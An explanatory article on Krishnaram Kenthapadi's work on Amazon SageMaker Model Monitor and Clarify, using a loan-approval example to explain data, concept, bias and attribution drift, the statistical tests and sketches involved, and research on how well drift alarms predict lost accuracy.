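# Krishnaram Kenthapadi on monitoring deployed machine learning models: SageMaker Model Monitor and the Model Monitoring in Practice tutorials

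## Why deployed models need monitoring, and Kenthapadi's part in the work

Krishnaram Kenthapadi is a computer scientist who has spent much of his career on fairness, explainability and privacy in machine learning, the field in which programs learn rules from example data. That work includes model monitoring, which means checking a trained model once it is in use. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), which he wrote with six co-authors, describes a commercial monitoring system. The system is part of SageMaker, which Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers for building, training and running models. Model Monitor compares a model's current data and behaviour with a record from around the time of training, and alerts the model's owner if they have diverged.

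Deployed models need monitoring because a model that passes every test can still make bad predictions later. A deployed model is a trained model that makes predictions on real incoming data, using the patterns it found in its training data. Those patterns may stop holding if the world or the data feed changes, even if no part of the software breaks.

### How a loan model fails without an error message

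A lender might train a model on records of ten years of past loans. Each record lists the customer's age, income, debts, job and requested amount at the time of application. These are the model's inputs, or features. Each record also shows whether the customer repaid, which is the ground truth label, the true outcome the model is trained to predict. The model learns to estimate the probability of repayment from the features. It does well in testing, so the lender deploys it and approves every applicant whose estimated probability is above a cut-off.

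Now a web developer changes the application form to ask for monthly income instead of yearly income. A customer who earns $60,000 a year types 5,000. That is a valid number, so the model scores her as someone who earns $5,000 a year, and the lender turns her down. Nothing crashes, and the measures that engineers watch on ordinary software (response time, error counts, processor load) look normal.

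AWS warns in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, its guide for customers who want to replace the service, that models can "silently degrade" in this way. A model has been making bad predictions for some time before the first sign appears, which may be a loan officer finding applications it should have flagged or a fraud team seeing a jump in false alarms.

To catch the problem sooner, the lender needs a baseline to compare the new applications with. The baseline is a set of statistics that the lender computes on the training data, or on the validation data it held back for testing. If the average income is $62,000 in the baseline and $5,200 in last week's applications, the lender can find out within days that something has happened to the income field.

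This is data drift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs (how often each value or range of values occurs) relative to the baseline. Julien Simon introduced the service in a December 2019 AWS blog post, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, and described data drift as a gradual shift in the statistics of incoming data. Comparing inputs with the baseline also works for sudden shifts, such as one caused by a change to a form.

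Missing values do similar damage. One example in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* is an age field that becomes optional. Some applicants then leave it blank, and the code that prepares the data may fill in a zero or the average age. The model may go on producing scores, some of them based on these substitutes instead of the applicants' real ages.

Data can also drift without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the lender starts advertising to first-time buyers, and its applicants become younger, with shorter credit histories. (Another of the paper's examples is a shift in the demographics of home buyers.) Every number on every form is correct, but the distribution has changed. An engineer can repair a form in an afternoon, whereas a new population of applicants may require retraining the model on newer loans. If the training data included enough young borrowers for the model to learn how they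 repay, though, it may score the new applicants as accurately as anyone else and need no change. So after an alert about data drift, the lender still has to check whether the predictions have become worse.

A sharp rise in interest rates causes a different problem if the loans have variable rates. Suppose that among applicants with an income of $60,000 and debts of $20,000, five in a hundred defaulted during the years the training data cover, but nine in a hundred default after the rise. The model's inputs for these applicants are the same as before, so it gives them the same scores, which now understate their risk of default. This change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome the model predicts is called concept drift.

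A little notation makes the difference exact. Write $X$ for the features of an application and $Y$ for the outcome. The probability of seeing a given applicant with a given outcome splits into two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

Data drift is a change in $P(X)$, the mix of applicants. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance that an applicant with given features repays. They can occur separately, or one event can cause both. Which one the lender sees depends partly on the model's inputs. A rise in interest rates shows up immediately as data drift if the current rate is a feature. Otherwise, the inputs may look normal while the predictions become less accurate.

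The lender can detect data drift from the inputs alone, without ground truth labels. To measure concept drift directly, it needs labels, which come late in lending. The lender knows an applicant's income on the day of the application, but it may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Model Monitor's check on model quality therefore depends on the customer to supply labels. According to AWS, the check joins the stored labels to the model's predictions and computes accuracy and related scores on a schedule. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove concept drift, since a shift towards applicants for whom the model was always less accurate would also lower the average.

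When Amazon (2019) launched the service, it advertised "concept drift detection", but the method it described compares incoming data with baseline statistics from training, which is a check for data drift by the definitions above. Amazon's first example was also about interest rates, which affect predictions of home purchases. Comparing inputs can detect a rise in rates if the rate is one of the inputs, but it can't establish that people with the same features now behave differently.

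Averages can also hide failures. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of the lender's applicants, and the model's accuracy for that group drops from 90% to 80% while its accuracy for everyone else stays the same. Overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, which a team could easily mistake for noise.

To see such a change, the lender has to compare groups using a fairness metric, a number that measures how differently a model treats them. One simple metric is the gap between two groups' approval rates. Say the lender approves 60% of men and 58% of women at launch, and decides to tolerate a gap of up to five percentage points. A year later it approves 60% of men and 49% of women, a gap of 11 points. This is bias drift, which occurs when a fairness metric moves outside its acceptable range after deployment.

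The model has not changed in the meantime, so the cause must lie in the data it receives. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* explains that bias can arise or get worse when live data differ from training data. For example, if women leave the optional age field blank more often than men do, bad guesses at the missing ages mostly affect women. AWS's sample notebook *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Model Bias Monitor* notes that shifts in live data can be temporary or permanent, and gives the example of a home-price model whose training data reflect mortgage rates that no longer apply.

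Whether the lender needs labels to detect bias drift depends on the metric. It can measure the gap in approval rates using only the model's decisions and each applicant's group. To measure a gap in accuracy, it also needs to know who repaid, so it again has to wait a long time for outcomes.

The last kind of drift concerns feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions. SageMaker Clarify is the companion tool that computes these attributions, along with bias metrics. Simon gave a lending example in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Detects Bias*, the AWS post that announced the tool. A model approves Alice's credit application with a score of 87.5%. Her credit score adds 32.4 points and her employment status adds 27.2, while her income subtracts 5. The lender can rank the features by their importance to the model by averaging the size of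 such contributions over many applications.

Attribution drift is a change in which features matter most. It can happen even when a model's internal numbers are fixed, because the ranking depends on the applications as well as on the model. In the earlier example of the form that asks for monthly income, income might rank third in the baseline, behind credit score and employment. Once every applicant appears to earn a twelfth of the true figure, income lowers many scores and may rank first. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* makes the general point that drift in the live data can produce drift in the attributions.

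*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* points out that the lender needs no labels for this check either, since it can compute attributions from the model and its inputs alone. Unlike a plain comparison of inputs, the check reflects how much the model uses each feature. A large shift in a feature that the model barely uses has little effect on the ranking, but a shift in an important feature can reorder it. A new ranking doesn't show that the predictions are wrong, because first-time buyers could change the ranking and still repay as the model predicts.

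### Kenthapadi at LinkedIn, Amazon and Fiddler AI

Kenthapadi came to monitoring from work on fairness. On his homepage, he writes that he led a fairness-aware version of LinkedIn Talent Search, which recruiters use to find candidates, and describes it as one of the early large-scale deployments of responsible AI in industry. He then became a principal scientist at Amazon AWS AI, where he led the work on fairness, explainability, privacy and model understanding, and he writes that he shaped Clarify "from inception to launch". AWS thanks him by name, along with five colleagues, in Simon's post about Clarify, which supports his connection to the product.

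His part in Model Monitor is less clear. He names Clarify among his Amazon projects but not Model Monitor, which suggests that his main contribution was to the bias and attribution checks that Clarify later brought to the service. The record doesn't show that he designed the original check for data drift. He is listed last of the paper's seven authors, after Alan Tan and Michele Donini. In computer science, the last place often goes to a senior researcher who guided the project, but the order of names doesn't establish what each person did.

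The published version lists Tan and Donini under Amazon AWS AI and Kenthapadi under Fiddler AI, with a note that he did the work while at Amazon. He had moved to Fiddler by April 2022, when he appeared on the MLOps Community podcast as its chief scientist and said that companies monitor their models because of social responsibility, regulation, and the effect on business results.

Fiddler raised $32 million in June 2021. *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup* (Vanian, 2021) describes the company's product as tools that help engineers monitor machine learning systems, and lists Amazon's Alexa Fund among the investors. Kenthapadi had already presented tutorials on explainable AI with Fiddler's founder, Krishna Gade, in 2019 and 2020.

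The people who described Model Monitor worked for the company that sold it, and by the time of publication one of them worked for another seller of monitoring tools. The general case for monitoring doesn't depend on their word, because anyone can follow the income field from form to rejection letter. But their commercial interest is a good reason to want independent tests of how reliably a particular product catches such a fault.

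Kenthapadi has since left Fiddler. He lists his current post as Chief Scientist, Clinical AI, at Oracle Health, where he leads the AI work on a digital assistant for clinicians and on other products.

### Chronology

- **3 December 2019:** Amazon announces Model Monitor at its re:Invent conference, together with five other additions to SageMaker. The first version checks for data drift.
- **8 December 2020:** AWS launches Clarify, through which Model Monitor gains checks for bias drift and attribution drift. Customers in AWS's China regions get both in March 2021, along with the check on model quality, as AWS (2021) announced.
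- **26 November 2021:** Donini submits the first preprint of the Model Monitor paper, which draws on more than a year and a half of production use.
- **23 June 2022:** FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, hosts the first of the Model Monitoring in Practice tutorials. Kenthapadi's co-presenters are Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard, Pradeep Natarajan of Amazon Alexa AI and Mehrnoosh Sameki of Microsoft.
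- **August 2022:** The paper appears at KDD, a leading conference on data mining, in Washington, DC. The tutorial is on the programme of the same conference.
- **1 May 2023:** The last listed tutorial takes place at The Web Conference.
- **30 July 2026:** AWS closes Model Monitor to new customers, a date it gives in AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics*. Existing customers can go on using the service, but AWS plans no new features.

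## December 2019: detecting data drift with SageMaker Model Monitor

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* describes the system after more than two years of use, when it checked for more than data drift. A single loan application is enough to show how its parts fit together.

### From a loan application to an alert

Suppose the lender hosts its model on SageMaker, and an application arrives at 14:05. The application goes to the model's endpoint, the address where other software sends prediction requests. The endpoint returns a score, and Model Monitor saves the input and output to disk as lines of text. Because it records only inputs and outputs, the lender can turn on this data capture without changing the model's code. A background program then uploads the records to S3, Amazon's storage service, whenever enough data has built up or enough time has passed. Each record goes into a folder for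 its year, month, day and hour. The hours are in UTC because local clocks skip or repeat an hour when daylight saving time starts or ends.

Capture changed processor and memory use by less than 1% on several types of machine, according to the paper. It was also meant to put little load on the disk and the network, but the paper gives no figures for those. Capture stops when the disk gets too full, so AWS's *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* recommends keeping disk use below 75%. Stopping capture protects the predictions, but a surge of traffic could leave a gap in the lender's records when the lender would most want them.

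For checks that need labels, the lender must include an identifier, such as a loan number, in each request. When a borrower repays or defaults, perhaps two years later, the lender uploads the outcome with the same identifier. A separate job matches outcomes to predictions and stores the joined records in S3, where the lender's own programs and other companies' monitoring tools can also read them.

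Before the scheduled checks can run, the lender runs a job that computes the baseline statistics and suggests constraints, for example that income is a number and is never negative. Later jobs compute the same statistics on the captured data and list the violations. According to AWS's *Schema for Violations (constraint_violations.json file)*, the standard checks look for changed data types, missing values, missing or extra columns, unfamiliar categories, and distributions too far from the baseline. The monthly income that the applicant typed into the changed form would fail only the last of these checks.

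The job sends its results to CloudWatch, AWS's service for metrics and alarms, which can alert an operator. In one of the paper's examples, the alert is about the wrong number of columns. The operator may find that another team's software has stopped splitting a category, such as job type, into separate yes-or-no columns. Undoing that team's latest release may then be the quickest fix.

The paper's title refers to "real-time insights", but the analysis runs in hourly batches. The job for 14:00 to 15:00 cannot start before 15:00, and the scheduler adds a random delay of up to twenty minutes so that customers' jobs don't all start together. The application from 14:05 may wait 75 minutes before the analysis begins. A fault that might otherwise go unnoticed for weeks can be found quickly this way, but far too late to stop the lender from acting on the score.

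### Data sketches

A busy endpoint may run on many machines and receive millions of requests, and its owner may want statistics for an hour, a day or a month. Rereading the raw records each time would be slow and expensive, so Model Monitor uses data sketches, which are small summaries of a stream of numbers. A sketch can be updated with a new number, merged with another sketch, or finalized, which means computing the statistic from it.

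The paper's example is a running mean, for which the sketch holds only the count and sum of the numbers so far. Say one machine receives applications with incomes of $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, so its sketch holds a count of 3 and a sum of 180,000. A second machine receives $50,000 and $80,000, so its sketch holds 2 and 130,000. Merging adds the counts and the sums to get 5 and 310,000, and finalizing divides the sum by the count to get $62,000. (Averaging the two machines' means would give $62,500, which is wrong because the machines handled different numbers of applications.) The lender can merge 24 hourly sketches in the same way to get the mean for a day.

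A standard deviation needs one more running total, the sum of the squares. No small summary can give the exact median, because almost any income seen so far could turn out to be the median, depending on what arrives later. But an approximation is usually good enough. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sketch may return anything between the 49th and 51st percentiles.

The obvious way to approximate a median is to keep a random sample of $n$ incomes. On average, half of the sample lies below the true median, with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Keeping two standard errors within the tolerance requires

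$$2 \cdot \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 10,000 incomes, and halving the tolerance takes four times as many.

A sketch can do better because it uses rank to choose which incomes to keep. If the lender already had a sorted list, it could keep the income at every second percentile, about 50 in all, and never be off by more than one percentile. Applications arrive unsorted, but a 2016 algorithm by Zohar Karnin (one of the paper's authors) and two colleagues gets close to this. It collects incomes in a buffer, sorts them when the buffer is full, discards every other one, and counts each remaining income twice.

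For example, a buffer might hold eight incomes, from $20,000 to $90,000 in steps of $10,000. A coin toss decides whether the algorithm keeps 20, 40, 60 and 80 (in thousands) or 30, 50, 70 and 90, and each income it keeps then counts as two. Three of the original incomes were at most $40,000, but the estimate is four if the algorithm keeps the first set and two if it keeps the second. Because the estimate is equally likely to be one too high or one too low, the errors tend to cancel over many buffers. The space this method needs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ only doubles the space. Model Monitor also keeps a random sample for statistics that have no known sketch.

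### Testing for a difference that matters

With enough data, the textbook test for comparing two data sets flags differences too small to matter, because it only calculates how likely such a large difference would be if both sets came from the same distribution. Suppose the baseline and the live data each contain a million applications, incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, and the two averages differ by $200. The standard error of that difference is about $42, so a t-test, the usual test for a difference between two means, would reject equality with great confidence, even though no lender needs to know about a $200 difference.

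The lender could ignore significance and raise an alarm whenever the averages differ by more than, say, $2,000. That works when there is a lot of data. But the average of 50 applications can easily be $5,000 off by chance, and Model Monitor's designers wanted the tool to work on endpoints with little traffic too. They therefore combined a significance test with a threshold, and asked how likely it is that the live data come from a distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the baseline.

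For means, $\varepsilon$ is simply an amount of money that the lender considers too small to matter. The paper doesn't print a formula for its variant of the t-test, but a natural one subtracts the tolerance first:

$$t = \frac{|\bar{x}_{\text{live}} - \bar{x}_{\text{base}}| - \varepsilon}{\text{standard error}}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at $2,000, the difference of $200 makes $t$ negative, so there is no alarm. A difference of $5,000 in 50 applications has a standard error of about $4,200, so $t$ is only 0.7, which is too small to raise an alarm. The form that asks for monthly income lowers the average by almost $57,000, and 50 applications would be enough to detect that easily.

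A test of means misses changes that leave the mean alone. If the lender lost its middle-income applicants and gained equal numbers of poorer and richer ones, the average might not move. The paper's other test is a variant of the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. The standard statistic uses the cumulative distributions $F$ and $G$, where $F(x)$ is the share of the baseline at or below $x$ and $G(x)$ is the same share of the live data:

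$$D = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|$$

The paper gives a different formula. It takes $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, the probabilities of the individual values, and computes $\max_x |p(x) - q(x)|$. On a histogram, this is the largest gap between two matching bars. The two formulas can give different answers for the same data, as four income bins show:

| Income | Baseline share | Live share | Bar gap | Baseline, cumulative | Live, cumulative | Cumulative gap |
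|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| $30,000–60,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| $60,000–90,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Over $90,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The largest bar gap is 0.10, and the largest cumulative gap is 0.20. The cumulative gap is bigger because it adds together the growth in both of the lower bins. The bar gap depends on how finely the lender cuts the bins. If the lender splits each bin into two equal halves, the bar gap falls to 0.05 while the cumulative gap stays at 0.20.

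According to AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*, the service computes the cumulative gap for numerical features. It reports a violation when the distance is above a threshold, which is 0.1 by default. The shift in the table therefore raises an alarm at the default setting, but the paper's formula would give exactly 0.10 and no alarm. The settings file has no option for a t-test.

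The bar gap does make sense for categories such as job type, which have no natural order and therefore no meaningful cumulative distribution. For these features, AWS uses a distance named "LInfinity" by default and offers a chi-squared test as the alternative. AWS's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)*, a page about a metric in Clarify, also defines KS as the largest bar gap, so the paper isn't alone in using the name this way.

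Customers can also choose between a "simple" distance and a "robust" one, which AWS intends for small samples. The choice matters a lot on an endpoint with little traffic. Even if nothing has changed and the baseline is large, the simple cumulative distance for 50 incomes will exceed 0.1 about two times in three. With around 185 incomes, that falls to one time in twenty.

Model Monitor computes these statistics only for tabular data (rows and columns), so for a model that labels photographs, it can check only the labels. Customers with other kinds of data have to supply their own analysis program, and the paper describes one for text. It uses BERT, a language model, to turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and averages these into one embedding per text. It then computes the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) between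 each new text and every training text, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. Averaging the similarities is equivalent to comparing each new text with a single average direction, so texts on a new subject could go unnoticed if their embeddings happen to be at the usual angle to that direction.

### Retraining on a schedule or on demand

Many customers wanted to know when to retrain their models. Retraining takes computing time, and so does gradually replacing the old model, but waiting too long leads to bad predictions. The paper uses a simulation to compare a fixed schedule with an adaptive rule that triggers retraining when the model's recent error passes a threshold.

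The simulated model has one input, $x$, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true outcome is $y = ax + b$. After every 100 examples, the simulation shifts $a$ and $b$ by random amounts with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Retraining costs one unit and sets the model's parameters to the current true values. The fixed schedule retrains at regular intervals, and the adaptive rule retrains when the root mean squared error (RMSE) over the last 100 examples is too high.

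If the model still uses old values $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$, its expected squared error is

$$(a - \hat{a})^2 + (b - \hat{b})^2.$$

If each parameter gets its own random shift, this averages 4 after one shift, 12 after two and 24 after three. But individual shifts vary a lot, and about a quarter are smaller than 0.5 in size. A fixed schedule retrains after tiny and large shifts alike, while the adaptive rule can delay retraining when the shift is tiny. In repeated runs, the adaptive rule gave a clearly better trade-off between error and the number of retrainings.

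The simulation is easier for the adaptive rule than real lending would be. The rule receives each true outcome immediately, whereas the lender waits months or years. Retraining is instant and perfect, but in practice the lender would need enough new loans to learn from. The outcomes also contain no random noise, so a freshly retrained model has no error and the threshold can't be triggered by chance.

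More importantly, the relation between $x$ and $y$ changes in the experiment, but the distribution of $x$ does not. This is concept drift, so Model Monitor's tests on the inputs would not have detected any of the shifts. The experiment supports retraining based on measured error, which the lender needs labels to calculate, but it is not evidence for the input check that Amazon launched in 2019.

Even the advantage of the adaptive rule depends on the set-up. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran similar comparisons with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took over. Labels still arrived immediately, but the predictions were noisy. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat both error-based rules by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on simulated data with a single abrupt or gradual drift. Noise had often triggered the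 error-threshold rule, using up its retrainings before the drift came. The error-based rules did better only when conditions kept switching between two states. When the model also updated slightly after every example, the choice of rule made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons.

### Data drift alarms and lost accuracy

The Model Monitor paper doesn't measure how often its data drift tests catch harmful changes or raise alarms over harmless ones. This gap is common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, and only nine evaluated it in live production. The best evidence on detection and false alarm rates comes from studies of other detectors that also work without labels.

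Several of these found many harmless alarms. While looking for test data, Dasari examined 590,000 card transactions with 428 features. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests showed that 190 of the features had shifted between the earlier and later halves of the data, but the fraud model's accuracy did not consistently decline. However, I would not count all 190 alarms as evidence against Model Monitor's method.

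With about 295,000 transactions on each side, a gap of around 0.005 between the cumulative distributions is enough to be statistically significant at the level Dasari used. AWS's default threshold is twenty times that gap.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested detectors on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 examples. In seven of the shifts, the model's accuracy fell by less than 4.8 percentage points or even rose, and the authors classed these as benign. One standard detector, D-MMD, which looks for any difference between two sets of data, raised an alarm every time on five of the seven. In one of those five, accuracy had gone up by 9.4 points. The same detector caught most of the harmful shifts, but an alarm that goes off either way tells the lender little. (A lender might also object to calling a loss of 4.5 points benign.)

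The reason is fairly simple. Let $M$ be the set of applications that the model gets wrong. If the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, the loss of accuracy is

$$P_{\text{live}}(M) - P_{\text{base}}(M),$$

the growth in the share of applications that fall in $M$. A drift test responds to movement anywhere, even if this share stays the same, as it might with the first-time buyers. Nguyen and colleagues designed their own detector to respond to harm, and it stayed silent at least 92% of the time on four of the seven benign shifts. On two others it almost always raised an alarm.

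Input tests can also miss real damage, as they would have in the retraining simulation. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) includes an experiment on Covertype, a dataset of forest types. Swapping the labels of two similar types in a region with 22% of the data left every input monitor at zero, because the inputs had not changed.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to test a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their detector needed no labels, but it compared the outputs of a trained classifier instead of the raw inputs, which makes it more sensitive to changes that affect predictions. The shifts it found were associated with worse performance, overall or in particular groups of patients.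 It also raised no alarm when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The researchers tuned the detector and the updating rule for these hospitals and warn that the best settings may differ elsewhere.

Even when an alarm is correct, the lender still has to find the cause, which affects how much harm to expect. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, showed this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a fault in the data pipeline fills in zeros for people whose listening hasn't changed. One standard way to estimate performance without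 labels is to reweight old, labelled customers to resemble the new ones. This method's estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had really changed, and by 0.16 when the pipeline had failed. Similarly, the lender's drift test gives the same alarm whether recorded income dropped because of a recession or a changed form.

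## December 2020: adding bias drift and attribution drift

The data drift tests treat all of the lender's applicants as one population. After the 2019 launch, customers told Amazon they wanted to see differences emerging between groups as well as the model's overall quality, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*.

Some companies were already doing such checks by hand. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, describe data scientists who turned compliance rules into code, pieced together open-source packages and collected screenshots for auditors. Once a model was in use, they had to repeat the tests regularly in case a change in the data had introduced bias. (Kenthapadi is the last of the paper's 21 authors.)

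Clarify, which AWS launched in December 2020, automated this work. Model Monitor still captures the data and schedules the jobs, while Clarify does the calculations. Attributions require many extra predictions, so Clarify starts its own temporary copy of the model. This keeps the artificial requests from slowing the live endpoint or being mixed in with the captured applications.

In the first few months, monitoring made up 42% of Clarify jobs, split evenly between bias and attributions. Hardt and colleagues took this as a sign that customers had reached a mature stage. But a single hourly schedule produces 168 jobs a week, so a few customers could account for much of that share.

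### Measuring bias and raising an alarm

The bias jobs compute some metrics from the true outcomes and others from the model's predictions, as AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis* explains. One of the simplest is the difference in positive proportions in labels (DPL):

$$\text{DPL} = q_a - q_d$$

Here $q_d$ is the share of positive labels in the group the user thinks may be at a disadvantage, and $q_a$ is the share among everyone else. Suppose the lender has outcomes for 200 men, of whom 180 repaid, and 200 women, of whom 160 repaid. DPL is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A value of zero would mean both groups repaid at the same rate.

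DPL describes the borrowers, not the model's decisions about them. A different metric, the difference in positive proportions in *predicted* labels (DPPL), measures the gap in approval rates. In the earlier example, the model approved 60% of men and 49% of women, so DPPL is 0.11.

The two can differ. Hardt and colleagues trained a model on the German Credit data, 1,000 applications labeled as good or poor credit, and compared foreign workers with everyone else. The labels differed little between the groups (a DPL of −0.055), but the predictions differed a lot (a DPPL of 0.27 and a ratio between the groups' positive rates of 0.73). These figures imply that the model predicted good credit for about 73% of foreign workers and for practically everyone else. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only about 3% of the applicants were not foreign workers. Still, a lender who monitored only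 DPL would have missed it.

In lending, DPL can even shrink as a model's treatment of women gets worse, because the lender learns whether people repay only if it approved them. If the model starts to approve only the safest women, the women who get loans will repay more often than before, and a DPL of 0.10 will shrink.

Whichever metric the lender chooses, it must also choose an acceptable range, say −0.05 to 0.05. A small batch of data could fall outside the range by chance, so Clarify uses a method called the bootstrap to estimate how much the metric might vary:

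1. The job draws a random sample from the live records, with replacement, so some borrowers appear several times and others not at all.
2. It computes the metric on this sample, and then repeats the draw and the calculation a number of times.
3. It uses the spread of the results to form a 95% confidence interval for the metric.
4. It raises an alarm only if the interval and the acceptable range don't overlap.

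For the 400 borrowers above, a 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. Part of it lies inside the acceptable range, so there is no alarm, even though the measured gap is twice the limit. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women repaying at the same rates, the interval narrows to about 0.08 to 0.12, and the alarm goes off. The lender gets fewer false alarms this way but learns about real gaps later.

### The Adult case study

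*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* includes one test of this procedure. It uses the Adult data set from the UCI repository, which holds US census records labelled by whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained a logistic regression model (a simple classifier) on 60% of the records and used the other 40% as a test set. On the full test set, DPL was −0.199. The paper doesn't name the two groups.

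The researchers then drew samples of various sizes from the test set and ran the alarm procedure 100 times at each size. In each bootstrap round, they resampled 80% of the available records. They repeated all this with three acceptable ranges:

| Case | Acceptable range | Correct response | About 200 records | About 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | −0.219 to 0.219 | No alarm | Right over 80% of the time | Almost always right, except with five bootstrap rounds |
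| Medium bias | −0.109 to 0.109 | Alarm | Right slightly less often | Almost always right |
| High bias | Exactly 0 | Alarm | Right over 80% of the time | Almost always right |

The names of the cases are a little confusing, because all three use the same data, with a gap of 0.199 between the groups, and differ only in the range. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can determine whether a fixed number lies inside a range, despite the noise in a small sample. It doesn't show how quickly the procedure would detect a growing gap, or what it would do with a batch in which half the records came from before the change.

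The high-bias case is also easier than any the lender is likely to face. Because the acceptable range is exactly zero, any gap, however small, will trigger the alarm once there is enough data. Model Monitor's designers added a tolerance to their drift tests because of the same problem. The no-bias case is harder, since the true value lies only 0.02 inside the range.

DPL uses only labels, so these results don't depend on the logistic regression model. The paper reports that metrics based on predictions, such as the difference in accuracy between groups, led to similar conclusions, but it gives no figures for them.

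Based on the experiment, the authors set the defaults to a sample size of 200 and five bootstrap rounds. They wrote that the number of rounds had little effect on accuracy, although they had just reported five rounds as the one exception. The exception arises because the smallest and largest of five random values enclose, on average, only two-thirds of the distribution they come from, which is a poor basis for a 95% interval. An interval that is too narrow can miss the acceptable range by chance and cause a false alarm.

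False alarms matter more when the check runs often. A check that is right "over 80%" of the time when nothing is wrong could still raise a false alarm in nearly a fifth of its runs. Even at a rate of one in ten, an hourly check would produce two or three false alarms a day. Running more rounds would reduce them with little extra computation for most bias metrics, since the job mainly has to count records again.

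### SHAP scores and their ranking

Clarify computes feature attributions with SHAP, which is based on a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's scores for an applicant and a reference applicant. The reference is typically an average or uninformative example, according to AWS's *Model Explainability*.

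Suppose the model gives the reference applicant a 50% chance of repaying. Replacing only the reference income with Alice's raises the prediction to 60%, replacing only the credit score raises it to 70%, and replacing both raises it to 90%. Income therefore adds 10 points if it is replaced first and 20 points if it is replaced after the credit score. SHAP averages the two, which gives income 15 points. The same calculation gives the credit score 25 points, and the two contributions add up to the 40-point difference.

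With 50 features, there are more than a quadrillion combinations to try. Clarify therefore uses an approximation, KernelSHAP, which needs only the model's outputs and so works with almost any kind of model. It is still slow. Hardt and colleagues needed 13.5 hours to explain 100,000 examples with one machine for the analysis and one for the model, and 3 hours and 17 minutes with two of each. A lender with a busy endpoint would have to pay for more machines or analyse a sample.

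The monitoring job ranks the features by the average size of their contributions, and compares the live ranking with the baseline ranking using a score called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

In this formula, $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are the features in place $i$ of the baseline and live rankings, and $a(f)$ is a feature's attribution in the baseline. The logarithm gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. If the order is unchanged, the numerator and denominator are equal and NDCG is 1. Clarify raises an alert if NDCG falls below 0.90.

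AWS illustrates this with a model for college admissions. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade point average (GPA) and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, so the order has reversed. The calculation is

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{0.05 + 0.50 \times 0.63 + 0.70 \times 0.5}{0.70 + 0.50 \times 0.63 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx \frac{0.715}{1.040} \approx 0.69,$$

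which is well below the threshold. Working through the other possible orders shows what the alert can miss:

| Live order | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, GPA, class rank (unchanged) | 1.00 | No |
| SAT, class rank, GPA | 0.94 | No |
| GPA, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| GPA, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | Yes |
| Class rank, SAT, GPA | 0.71 | Yes |
| Class rank, GPA, SAT | 0.69 | Yes |

The second most important feature can overtake the first without triggering an alert. This is sensible if the two started out almost equal, because a slight change could reverse them. But NDCG uses only the order of the live attributions, so it would be 0.93 whether GPA overtook SAT score by 0.51 to 0.50 or by 0.90 to 0.06.

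For the same reason, NDCG doesn't detect a collapse in the attributions that preserves their order. If a fault cut the three attributions to 0.07, 0.05 and 0.005, the model would barely distinguish one applicant from another, but NDCG would still be 1.

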